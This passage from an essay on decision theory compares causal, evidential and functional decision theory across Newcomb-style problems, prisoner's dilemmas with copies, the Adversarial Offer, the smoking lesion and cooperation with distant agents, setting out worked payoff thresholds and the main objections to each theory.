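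The same limit applies to copies. An agent that expects someone to copy it tomorrow should resolve today to cooperate with the copy. The copy will inherit the resolution, so each will get 5 instead of 1. If the copy already exists, a resolution made now changes only one of the two players, so CDT gives no reason to make it.

### Could you be the simulation?

Neal's argument, described earlier, keeps the causal rule and still arrives at one-boxing. Let *s* be the probability that you are Omega's simulation. Taking only box B gains the real person $1,000,000 if you are, and costs $1,000 if you are not. A CDT agent should therefore take only box B when

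1,000,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*),

which is to say when *s* is above 1/1001, or about a tenth of one percent. With one simulation, one real person and no way to tell which you are, *s* is one-half, and taking only box B is better by $499,500 on average. The argument extends to the transparent boxes. To find out what you would do on seeing a full box, Omega has to show a full box to the simulation, so seeing the million doesn't prove that you are the real person.

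The argument assumes that you can't tell whether you are the simulation and that, if you are, you care about the money the real person will get. A simulation that wanted money only for itself would gain nothing by filling a box that someone else will open.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers whether the argument needs a simulation. Perhaps you should think that you might be an entity in the predictor's mind even if it does not literally simulate you. This is harder to accept, because if Omega works from a page of notes, it's not clear that the notes contain anyone you could be.

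The argument also doesn't lead to cooperation in general. Two exact copies who choose in separate rooms may not know which is which, but neither one's move causes the other's, so under CDT both still defect. In Dai's game, Omega's agents might simulate yours to predict its choice, but they cooperate whatever they predict. A CDT agent that suspects it is their simulation therefore has nothing to gain by cooperating.

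### A causal agent that pays to lose

Lewis could say that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a CDT agent loses money it could have kept by walking away. In their "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would *not* buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and both buyer and seller know this.

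Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only a quarter of the time, so the purchase loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). Under EDT and other one-boxing theories, the buyer should decline.

CDT uses the probabilities that the buyer had before choosing. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of the first box, the second box or neither. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box appears to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 in expectation, so the CDT agent buys it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

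The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75 percent of the time. She only has to predict which box the buyer will take better than a coin toss would, and put in slightly more than $2 instead of $3.

A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent that cannot bind itself foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the fee. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. A causal theorist may reply, as Schwarz does about plans in general, that Monday's agent doesn't control Tuesday's choice. But this reply doesn't apply to the first version, which has only one choice.

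Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), replies that CDT should not use the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. In the version he prefers, an act is rational only if it still looks best once you expect to choose it. Buying the first box fails this test. If you expect to buy it, you should think the money is probably in the second. Declining fails too, because if you expect to decline, you should think both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes that you should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit on average, while an EDT agent declines and gets nothing. Two-boxing and defecting both pass his test, so his version agrees with ordinary CDT about Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

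His reply works less well if the seller *can* foresee how the indecision will end. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and Omega's agents have the code of whatever you send. Schwarz grants that no choice or state of indecision is then stable. He thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but can understand someone who says that rationality has no answer here.

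Other causal theorists might change the formula. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that in similar cases CDT recommends the risky option only to risk-neutral agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. For each box, there is a set on which it is probably empty, so the buyer declines. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the probabilities.

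## The evidential view: cooperate when the correlation is strong enough

An EDT buyer would buy neither of the seller's two boxes, because buying either one is evidence that it is probably empty. For a similar reason, an EDT agent will cooperate with another agent whose reasoning is similar enough to its own. How similar it must be depends on the payoffs and on what the other agent does when their reasoning differs.

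### The rule and the case for it

EDT's formula for *V* weights each state of the world by its probability given the act. An EDT agent can divide up the states however it likes, whereas a CDT agent must use states it cannot influence and so needs beliefs about what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent calculates the same *V* for a given act whether the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty" or "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong".

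*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) rejects EDT but explains its appeal well. To work out how well you would do by performing an act, you need only consider the worlds in which you perform it. The probability of a state in those worlds is its probability given the act.

A CDT player who faces an exact copy and expects it to defect scores cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1. Yet if the player did cooperate, it would almost certainly get 5, because the copy would cooperate too. An evidential theorist sees no point in comparing options by payoffs that nobody should expect. A causal theorist replies that the scores measure what each act brings about, given facts the player cannot change, and are not meant as forecasts.

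### How much correlation is enough

Let *x* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that I do, and *y* the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. With the payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1, my options are worth:

- cooperate: 5*x*
- defect: 6*y* + (1 − *y*) = 5*y* + 1

Cooperating is better when *x* − *y* is above 1/5. An EDT agent therefore needs to know how much its own move should change its estimate of what the other player will do. We can't work this out from "the other player is 50 percent like me" unless we also say what happens the other half of the time.

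Suppose first that the other player matches me with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite. Then *x* is *p* and *y* is 1 − *p*:

- cooperate: 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5*p*
- defect: 1*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 5*p*

The first is larger when 10*p* exceeds 6, so *p* must be above 3/5. This is Lewis's threshold for these payoffs.

Now suppose that the other player matches me with probability *p* and otherwise acts independently. Cooperating gains me 4 if the player matches me and loses me 1 if it acts independently, so my expected gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1. As with the pool of opponents in Dai's game, cooperating is better when *p* is above 1/5, whatever the player does when it acts independently.

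| *p* | Otherwise the opposite: cooperate / defect | Otherwise a coin toss: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 / 4 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 / 2 | 4.5 / 1.5 |

At *p* = 0.4 the two models lead to opposite recommendations. In one, the other player does the opposite of what I do 60 percent of the time, and so is more likely to defect if I cooperate. In the other, the player tosses a coin 60 percent of the time but still tends to make the same choice as I do.

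The two thresholds differ because *p* means different things in the two models. In the first it is the total chance that our moves agree, while in the second it leaves out agreement by luck. A player who copies me 1/5 of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will agree with me 3/5 of the time (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2), so both thresholds describe the same strength of correlation. The first model suits cases where I know only how often the moves agree, and that rate is the same for cooperators and defectors, while the second suits a mixed pool where some opponents share my reasoning and the rest don't.

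An overall rate of agreement can also mislead. Sobel's stranger agrees with you 98 percent of the time, but *x* and *y* are equal, so an EDT agent defects against him.

### Hofstadter's superrationality

The best-known argument for cooperating with people who think as you do doesn't use probabilities. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each for a single move to play against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

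Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the right move in a symmetrical game, everyone who reasons correctly will find the same move. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Rational players will likewise all make the same choice, so each only needs to ask which choice gives the better result if everyone makes it. Hofstadter called a group of players "superrational" if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

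Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, took the correlation only partly into account. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. With that many cooperators, defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had used his own mind as a sample of the others' but ignored that they would do the same calculation. Fourteen of the 20 players defected.

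A causal theorist can accept that all rational players make the same move and still say that the move is to defect. Hofstadter's argument reaches cooperation only by letting each player compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, as if both were possible. He admitted that "choose" was a misleading word for this, since the players are working out an answer rather than picking one.

EDT reaches the same conclusion with weaker assumptions. It doesn't require a unique rational answer or players who are sure to find it, and it still applies when the players are only partly alike. Suppose each of the other players matches an EDT agent's choice with probability *p* and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating with probability *q*. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the agent cooperates when *p* is above (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*). This threshold rises from one-third if the independent players always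 defect to one-half if they always cooperate, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector in his game. An argument that assumes everyone will match can't supply a threshold, but it does give a reason to expect strangers to match, which EDT leaves to the agent's own estimates.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) keeps the name superrationality but prefers to base the argument on similar ways of deciding rather than on shared rationality. In his version, each of twenty players either gives the other nineteen $2 each or takes $5. Let *x* be the probability that another player cooperates if I cooperate, and *y* the probability that they cooperate if I take the $5. If *x* − *y* is the same for every other player, cooperating adds 19 × $2 × (*x* − *y*) to my expected winnings and costs me $5. Cooperating therefore has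 the higher expected payoff when *x* − *y* is above 5/38, or about 0.13.

Oesterheld argues that a player who exempts himself from cooperating should expect more of the others to defect as well. A player called Dennis, for example, would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But his reason for wanting this rule has nothing to do with his name, and every other player has a matching reason to exempt herself.

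### EDT in the three-agent game

Omega's agents in Dai's game run TDT, but an EDT agent in the paperclip maximizer's place would also cooperate. Half of its possible opponents reason as it does and the other half always defect, so *x* is one-half and *y* is zero.

Suppose the agent you submit runs EDT, knows how Omega's agents work, and can repeat their arithmetic. It will find that they cooperate whether it cooperates or defects. Its own move is then no evidence about theirs, so it defects to get 6 rather than the 5 it would get by cooperating. A less informed EDT agent might think that Omega's agents reason much as it does, in which case it would cooperate and get 5.

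In Dai's game, the extra knowledge is worth a point to the agent that has it. But knowledge can also be harmful, as Oesterheld shows with a story about a devious postal worker who can forecast everyone's move in the donation game. The postal worker tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice can then tell her almost nothing more about theirs, so she defects too. But the postal worker has given every player a similar forecast, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. They end up with little more than $5 each, when they could have had $38. Oesterheld's slogan is "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player could protect herself by committing to cooperate before she hears the forecast, and the updateless view includes this idea in its rule.

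EDT agrees with CDT that the submitter should send the defector. The submitter already knows what Omega's agents are like, so the choice of program is evidence only about how they will respond to it. This conclusion would need to be reconsidered if the choice were also evidence about how someone had selected the other two agents.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

EDT's critics have long argued that it gives bad medical advice. In the standard example, a lesion inclines people to smoke and causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Susan would enjoy smoking, but doing so would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to tell her to abstain, although abstaining won't remove the lesion. The son in Nozick's example makes the same mistake when he avoids an academic career because choosing it would be evidence that he has bad genes.

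Yudkowsky's version, which Oesterheld discusses, replaces the cigarettes with chewing gum and the cancer with fatal throat abscesses. Here the gum actually protects people:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90 percent of chewers carry the gene and only 10 percent of non-chewers do. Then about 81 percent of chewers die, compared with about 20 percent of non-chewers, even though chewing lowers the risk both for people with the gene and for people without it. An agent that only compared these two death rates would give up the gum.

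Defenders of EDT reply that the agent has better evidence than these figures. If the gene works by making people want gum, you can notice whether you want it before you decide. Once you have noticed this "tickle", chewing gives you no further evidence about your genes, and EDT recommends the gum. Oesterheld adds that the people in the study presumably didn't know that gum protected them. If you chew because you have read the study and thought about it, you have a reason they lacked, so your choice is only weak evidence about whether you share their gene.

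*Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that EDT's unwelcome advice is correct in the few cases where the tickle is missing. In those cases you don't know your own desires, so your choice is evidence about your health and, on the essay's view, you should use it.

The tickle defense may prove too much. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out Ellery Eells's general version of it. Eells assumed that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through that agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires then gets no further evidence about the prediction from its choice, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if it follows EDT. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* applies the argument to the prisoner's dilemma. If a prisoner knows his own mind well enough, his choice gives him no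 further evidence about the other prisoner's, so under EDT he should defect.

The evidential view still doesn't always agree with CDT. The same work describes Bas van Fraassen's variant, in which each prisoner might slip and make the move he did not choose, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. Knowing your beliefs and desires doesn't tell you whether you will slip, so the correlation returns. Brian Skyrms showed that Eells's argument can fail even if we grant its assumptions. Huttegger repairs the argument with a different model of deliberation and concludes that the two theories still conflict only when an agent expects to be less than fully effective at carrying out its choices.

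An evidential theorist who wants to chew the gum and cooperate with a copy therefore needs a reason to apply the defense only to the gum. Oesterheld's reason is that the gene causes the choice, whereas the copy's move is the output of the same reasoning. You can infer early on from your desires whether you probably have the gene, but you can't infer from them where your reasoning will end, and the copy's move depends on that.

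This seems right while you are still deliberating. But the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation. By then you may already know your own conclusion, and therefore the copy's, so your act gives you no new evidence about what the copy will do. An EDT agent that scores its options before reaching a conclusion will cooperate with its copy, but if it scores them again afterwards, when it is almost certain of the copy's move, it will see a gain of 1 from defecting.

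### Paying for better news

Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts for the good things they would indicate rather than for what they achieve. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor illustration of this, because FDT also recommends taking one box even though it doesn't manage the news. They propose a case without a predictor.

John's captors have secretly flipped a coin. If it landed heads, they will release him, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. A light flashes in each of two rounds, green for heads and red for tails, and it shows the right color 90 percent of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is also red, however the coin landed. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John now sees a red light, and he is sure that he would respond to a red light the same way each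 time.

If he is someone who doesn't pay, his chance of torture is 90 percent. If he is someone who pays, he may have already rigged the red light he is looking at, in which case it tells him less about the coin. Weighting each red light he might be looking at by its probability, he would put his chance of torture at about 87 percent. An EDT agent that minds torture enough will pay the dollar for this lower chance, although paying doesn't affect the coin. CDT and FDT agents won't pay.

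The case depends on what one should believe after losing one's memory, which is disputed, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one prominent answer John has no reason to pay. They suggest that the case could instead use a twin who will definitely make the same choice. If they are right, the example counts heavily against EDT, but less against cooperating with a copy, which an FDT agent also does.

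### Agents who are only slightly like you

With an exact copy, *x* − *y* is close to 1, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate it for two people who have merely read the same books. Oesterheld says that the general principles are hard to pin down, though people have fair intuitions about particular cases. He does suggest that when you act for a certain reason, you learn nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. If you cooperate because of superrationality, you learn nothing about what nineteen people who don't take superrationality seriously will do. He also thinks the argument rarely matters between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about each other than our own choices provide.

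His proposal concerns agents much further away. The universe, or a multiverse, is probably large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who think about these problems somewhat as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where you live. You can do 1 more unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover surrounded by art could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what she values. Neither of you can contact or affect the other. But if your generosity is evidence of hers, then according to EDT you have a reason to be generous.

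The correlation with any one such agent may be tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents don't correlate with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01 percent just 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. If that remainder is a billion agents, we should expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate. In a donation game with *N* other players, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the average of *x* − *y* is above 5/(2*N*), which is close to zero when *N* is large.

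This works because each cooperator in the donation game benefits everybody at once. A flourishing civilization might do that too, if many distant agents are glad it exists. But suppose a cooperator has only 100 units to share equally among all *N* agents. A larger universe has more cooperators, but each gives me a smaller share, so *N* cancels out and the average of *x* − *y* has to exceed 1/100 however large the universe. On Oesterheld's figures the average over all agents is one in a million, so cooperating would lose. He thinks it doesn't matter if we help many agents who give nothing back, but that is true only of benefits they don't use up.

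Oesterheld thinks it would be rare for distant agents to be *less* likely to cooperate if we do, and gives a mathematical reason why this can't be common. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. More generally, if cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents is at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)), because the variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative. The average can be as high as 1/4, so in a large population positive correlations can add up to far more than negative ones.

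It also wouldn't help to become an agent that does the opposite of everyone else. If you sent such a program to Dai's game, each of Omega's agents would expect 2.5 from cooperating (5 against its counterpart and 0 against your program) and 3.5 from defecting (1 and 6). Both would therefore defect, and your program would cooperate and get nothing.

Another objection is that our choices may correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values, so there would be little to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. This shows that suitable partners could exist, but it doesn't establish how strongly our choices correlate with theirs, which the calculation depends on.

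It is also unclear what cooperating would involve. Distant agents have no predefined options to cooperate or defect, and they differ in what they can do and whom they can help. Oesterheld recommends that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, which requires each of them to guess those values and arrive at similar weights without contact. Later work under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", some of it by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research institute, considers cases in which the agents' positions differ. CLR's *Overview* lists papers up to 2025 but describes the subject as "not currently one of our research priorities".

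## The functional view: choose for every instance of the same computation

An EDT agent cooperates with its copy because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but it does so because it and its copy are running the same computation. It chooses the output that would have the best results if every instance of that computation produced it.

### Putting the decision procedure into the model

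Yudkowsky and Soares describe all three theories in the same way. The agent has a model of its situation. For each available act, it alters the model to represent a world in which it performs that act, and works out the expected payoff there. Then it picks the act with the highest payoff. The theories differ only in how the agent alters the model:

- Under EDT, it conditions on the act, so everything correlated with the act changes too.
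- Under CDT, it sets the act by hand and recalculates only what the act causes.
- Under FDT, it sets the output of its decision procedure and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including its own act.

To choose for every instance of the same computation, an FDT agent needs a separate node in its model for "what my procedure outputs in this situation". This output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) state in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the method assumes that all implementations of the same function give the same result, even when the agent imagines that result being different.

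In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and Omega's prediction both depend on this node, because Omega predicts by modeling the procedure. If the agent supposes that the output is "one box", box B is probably full, and if it supposes that the output is "both boxes", box B is probably empty. The expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the procedure outputs "one box".

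The two theories disagree about chewing the gum because the agent's procedure affects whether it chews but not whether it carries the gene. An FDT agent therefore uses the same probability of carrying the gene for both options. If that probability is one-half, the risk of death is 48.5 percent with gum and 55 percent without. Chewing is safer whatever the probability, and the agent doesn't have to notice a "tickle" to reach this conclusion.

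| What changes when the agent supposes a different act? | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction based on a model of the agent's reasoning | changes | fixed | changes |
| The move of an exact copy | changes | fixed | changes |
| Whether the agent carries the gene | changes | fixed | fixed |

(The EDT column assumes that the agent hasn't already learned these things from its own desires or deliberation.)

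FDT treats predictors differently from genes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction against the charge that it is arbitrary by arguing that even a CDT agent makes it when it can commit itself early enough. Such an agent would commit to taking one box, but not to giving up smoking in the lesion case, because giving up smoking would not improve its health.

### What FDT avoids

An FDT agent's reason for cooperating with a copy doesn't weaken as the agent becomes sure of its choice, whereas an EDT agent's does. Even when the FDT agent is certain that both will cooperate, it still considers what would happen if the procedure they share output "defect", and in that case both would defect.

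Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which an EDT agent still does badly even if it knows its own mind. You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this.

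Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. If *t* is the probability of termites, an agent disposed to refuse loses 1,000,000*t* on average, and an agent disposed to pay loses a further 1,000(1 − *t*). CDT and FDT agents refuse. (So would an EDT agent that chose its policy before any letter came.)

One argument against CDT uses the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city he is predicted to be in, and the prediction is perfect. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000 and cannot save him, so an FDT agent stays. A CDT agent that expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee, but once it expects to flee, it thinks Death will be in Aleppo and wants to stay.

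Suppose the man values survival at $1,000,000 and could buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, for $1. Choosing a city by this coin would give him an even chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent would turn the coin down, because it already scores its options as though it had at least an even chance of escaping. The example is less decisive than it looks, because causal theorists disagree about what their theory recommends in such unstable cases.

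### Omega's two agents and the rule for cooperating

Suppose you have sent a defector to Dai's game and Omega has drawn the paperclip maximizer to play. The paperclip maximizer's move and the staple maximizer's move both depend on what TDT outputs for an agent in this position, but your defector's move doesn't. So the paperclip maximizer expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

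The two maximizers don't run strictly the same computation, but their computations differ only in that one refers to paperclips where the other refers to staples. Swapping "paperclips" and "staples" throughout a complete record of the paperclip maximizer's reasoning gives a correct record of the staple maximizer's reasoning, and both records end in the same move.

In the 2009 discussion that followed his outline of TDT, Yudkowsky gave a general rule for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent should cooperate if and only if its output being "cooperate" makes the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. With our payoffs, *x* − *y* must be above 1/5, as under EDT. But *x* is now the probability that the opponent cooperates, supposing that the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", and *y* is the probability that the opponent cooperates, supposing that it outputs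 "defect".

| Opponent | *x* | *y* | TDT agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 1 | 0 | cooperate |
| A known defector | 0 | 0 | defect |
| A program that always cooperates | 1 | 1 | defect |
| A stranger who tosses a coin | ½ | ½ | defect |
| The unknown opponent of one of Omega's agents | ½ | 0 | cooperate |

A TDT agent will therefore exploit an unconditional cooperator as readily as a CDT agent would. Two TDT agents can also defect against each other. If one wrongly believes that the other's move doesn't depend on TDT's output, it will defect, and the other will defect too if it knows about the mistake.

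### Ten voters

The same method works for larger groups. In a voting dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, each of ten agents can pay $1,000 to vote. If all ten vote, each receives $1,000,000, and otherwise they receive nothing. If all ten run FDT and know that the others do too, they will all make the same choice. Each gains $999,000 if FDT outputs "vote" and nothing if it outputs "abstain", so they all vote, even if they don't care about one another.

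A CDT agent takes the other nine votes as given, so it votes only if it thinks the chance that all nine will vote is above 1 in 1,000. If each of the others votes independently with a probability of only 0.47, that chance is just over 1 in 1,000. An agent can therefore have reason to vote without being convinced that the others will, although Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that ten CDT agents would stay at home unless they were already convinced. Unlike defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, abstaining doesn't dominate here. Ten CDT agents who expected each other to vote would all vote, but CDT gives them no reason to expect this.

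FDT's advantage in this game disappears if even one of the ten is sure to abstain, because voting then wastes $1,000. But Omega's agents still do better by cooperating when one possible opponent is a defector. If the links between voters are only imperfect, the advantage shrinks but remains. For example, if each of the other nine independently follows my output with probability 0.9 and otherwise abstains, all nine will vote with me about 39 percent of the time, so voting is still worth about $386,000 on average.

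### Supposing that a computation comes out differently

A deterministic procedure has only one output in a given situation, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one sum. To compare its options, an FDT agent has to suppose that the procedure gives an output it doesn't in fact give. Such an output is mathematically impossible, and there is no accepted account of what else would be true if it occurred. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. In their examples, they simply give the agent a diagram of what depends on what.

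Even if the agent asked instead what would happen under a *different* procedure, it would still have to imagine Omega's model of its actual procedure giving a different answer, because that is the procedure Omega models.

Schwarz, the causal theorist whose reply to the two-box seller appeared earlier, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives three reasons for doubting that anyone can make sense of these suppositions:

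- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows. But anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also be full, and it would contain a round square.
- An agent that is certain of basic arithmetic must also be certain that its procedure doesn't give the imagined output. If it supposes otherwise and keeps its arithmetic, its probabilities are no longer coherent.
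- It's unclear what to hold fixed. If FDT gave a different output in one problem, would it also give a different output in others? If so, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

Dai had raised a related problem in 2009. He pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement such as P = NP, or whether doing so made sense, and he asked how anyone could then calculate the correlation between two agents unless they were identical or easy to prove equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that people reason about uncertain mathematical facts all the time, apparently to good effect, and that anyone who describes a Newcomb problem already does this too. But he admitted that he had no formal theory of such reasoning.

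Logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent could use it to estimate how likely its copy is to cooperate, given that its own procedure outputs "cooperate". But this is a conditional probability, the kind EDT uses, and the agent can't use it to decide which links to keep when it supposes a different output.

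Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false. That comparison works only while the agent doesn't know what it will output. An agent that already knows it will cooperate must still be able to work out what would have followed from defecting.

They also argue that CDT is no better off, because a deterministic agent can physically perform only one act and must imagine performing the others. They say a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor has to imagine the prediction failing, which is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz denies this. When he imagines taking one box, he also imagines his decision function outputting "one box", and that scenario is possible.

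Even if both theories depend on strange suppositions, it is easier to see how a CDT agent could check its own. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone randomly assigns acts to agents in the same situation and records the results. An EDT agent only needs to watch what such agents do. They write that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know, "even in principle".

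*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing operation, starting from the case of a stranded hitchhiker whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that he will pay her later. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents would keep their way of making decisions over time, and give basic results for several versions of UDT. But even if an agent would keep using a theory, the theory must still specify what depends on the agent's choices.

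### How alike two programs must be

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same there as here, but computes the same answers as ours if the sign means the opposite. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right, and that FDT's advice therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

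A defender of FDT can reply that the agent doesn't need to settle this. Whatever the sign means, anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays. Swapping paperclips for staples is a similar translation, and an agent that can find such a translation knows how the other agent's move depends on its own.

This reply works for exact copies in disguise but helps much less with near-copies. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from 2026, raises the question of what FDT recommends if the other player is your brother, or if the players are successive versions of an AI model. The answer depends on whether the other player's procedure would have given a different output if yours had. Similar code doesn't guarantee similar behavior. If you add one instruction that reverses a program's final answer, the new program is almost identical to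 the old one but always does the opposite.

The essay considers filling the gap with conditional probabilities, so that the agent would ask how likely the other program is to cooperate given that its own procedure does. But then a gene that is correlated with the procedure's output counts as well, and FDT becomes a form of EDT. Counting only links to other *algorithms* doesn't solve the problem. Someone could redesign the smoking case so that an algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent would again have a reason not to smoke, although smoking still does no harm.

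The problem also affects choices that one person makes at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who wants to get fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but hates every trip. If this week's decision is the same as next week's in all relevant ways, she should expect that going now means going every week, so she goes. But she may be tired or have a cold this week, and FDT doesn't yet have a rule for deciding when such a difference is relevant.

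MacAskill thinks any such rule would make the right choice change too suddenly. If a gene changed, by tiny steps, into a predictor that models your reasoning, FDT would have to switch at some step from recommending both boxes to recommending one. This objection seems weaker. If dependence comes in degrees, the two expected payoffs can change gradually, and the recommendation switches where they cross. EDT's recommendation switches in the same way when a predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005.

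*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed recent account of similarity. It measures how similar two agents are by how much shorter a joint description of their programs is than two separate descriptions. Its idealized agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and they initially favor simpler universes. A universe has a shorter description if it contains similar agents, so these agents expect some similarity between themselves and others from the start. They can cooperate with a copy without reading its code.

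This answers part of Dai's question, since it allows degrees of similarity. But the reasoning is evidential, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents and never supposes that a computation has a different output. The measure also doesn't show whether two agents will make the same choice or opposite ones, since a program and a version with its choices reversed compress very well together. An agent must learn this from its predictions.

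### Does FDT do better?

Schwarz also rejects the claim that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. He asks us to compare agents who are already in the same situation. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. A CDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

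Defenders of FDT reply that this is like criticizing a gambler for losing a bet at excellent odds. An agent that refuses will occasionally be ruined by a blackmailer who misjudged it, but it will receive far fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but not that this makes refusing the right choice for someone who has already received the letter.

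His own example, "Procreation", is meant to be worse for FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having children, which makes him miserable, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and happy.

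The comparison is uneven, because Schwarz gives both men a father who followed FDT. If each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, most of the CDT sons would never have been born. By the man's own values, FDT then does better on average, though any CDT son who exists is still happier. The example also depends on FDT's practice of setting aside what the agent has observed, here his own existence. An agent could reject that practice and still cooperate with its copy.

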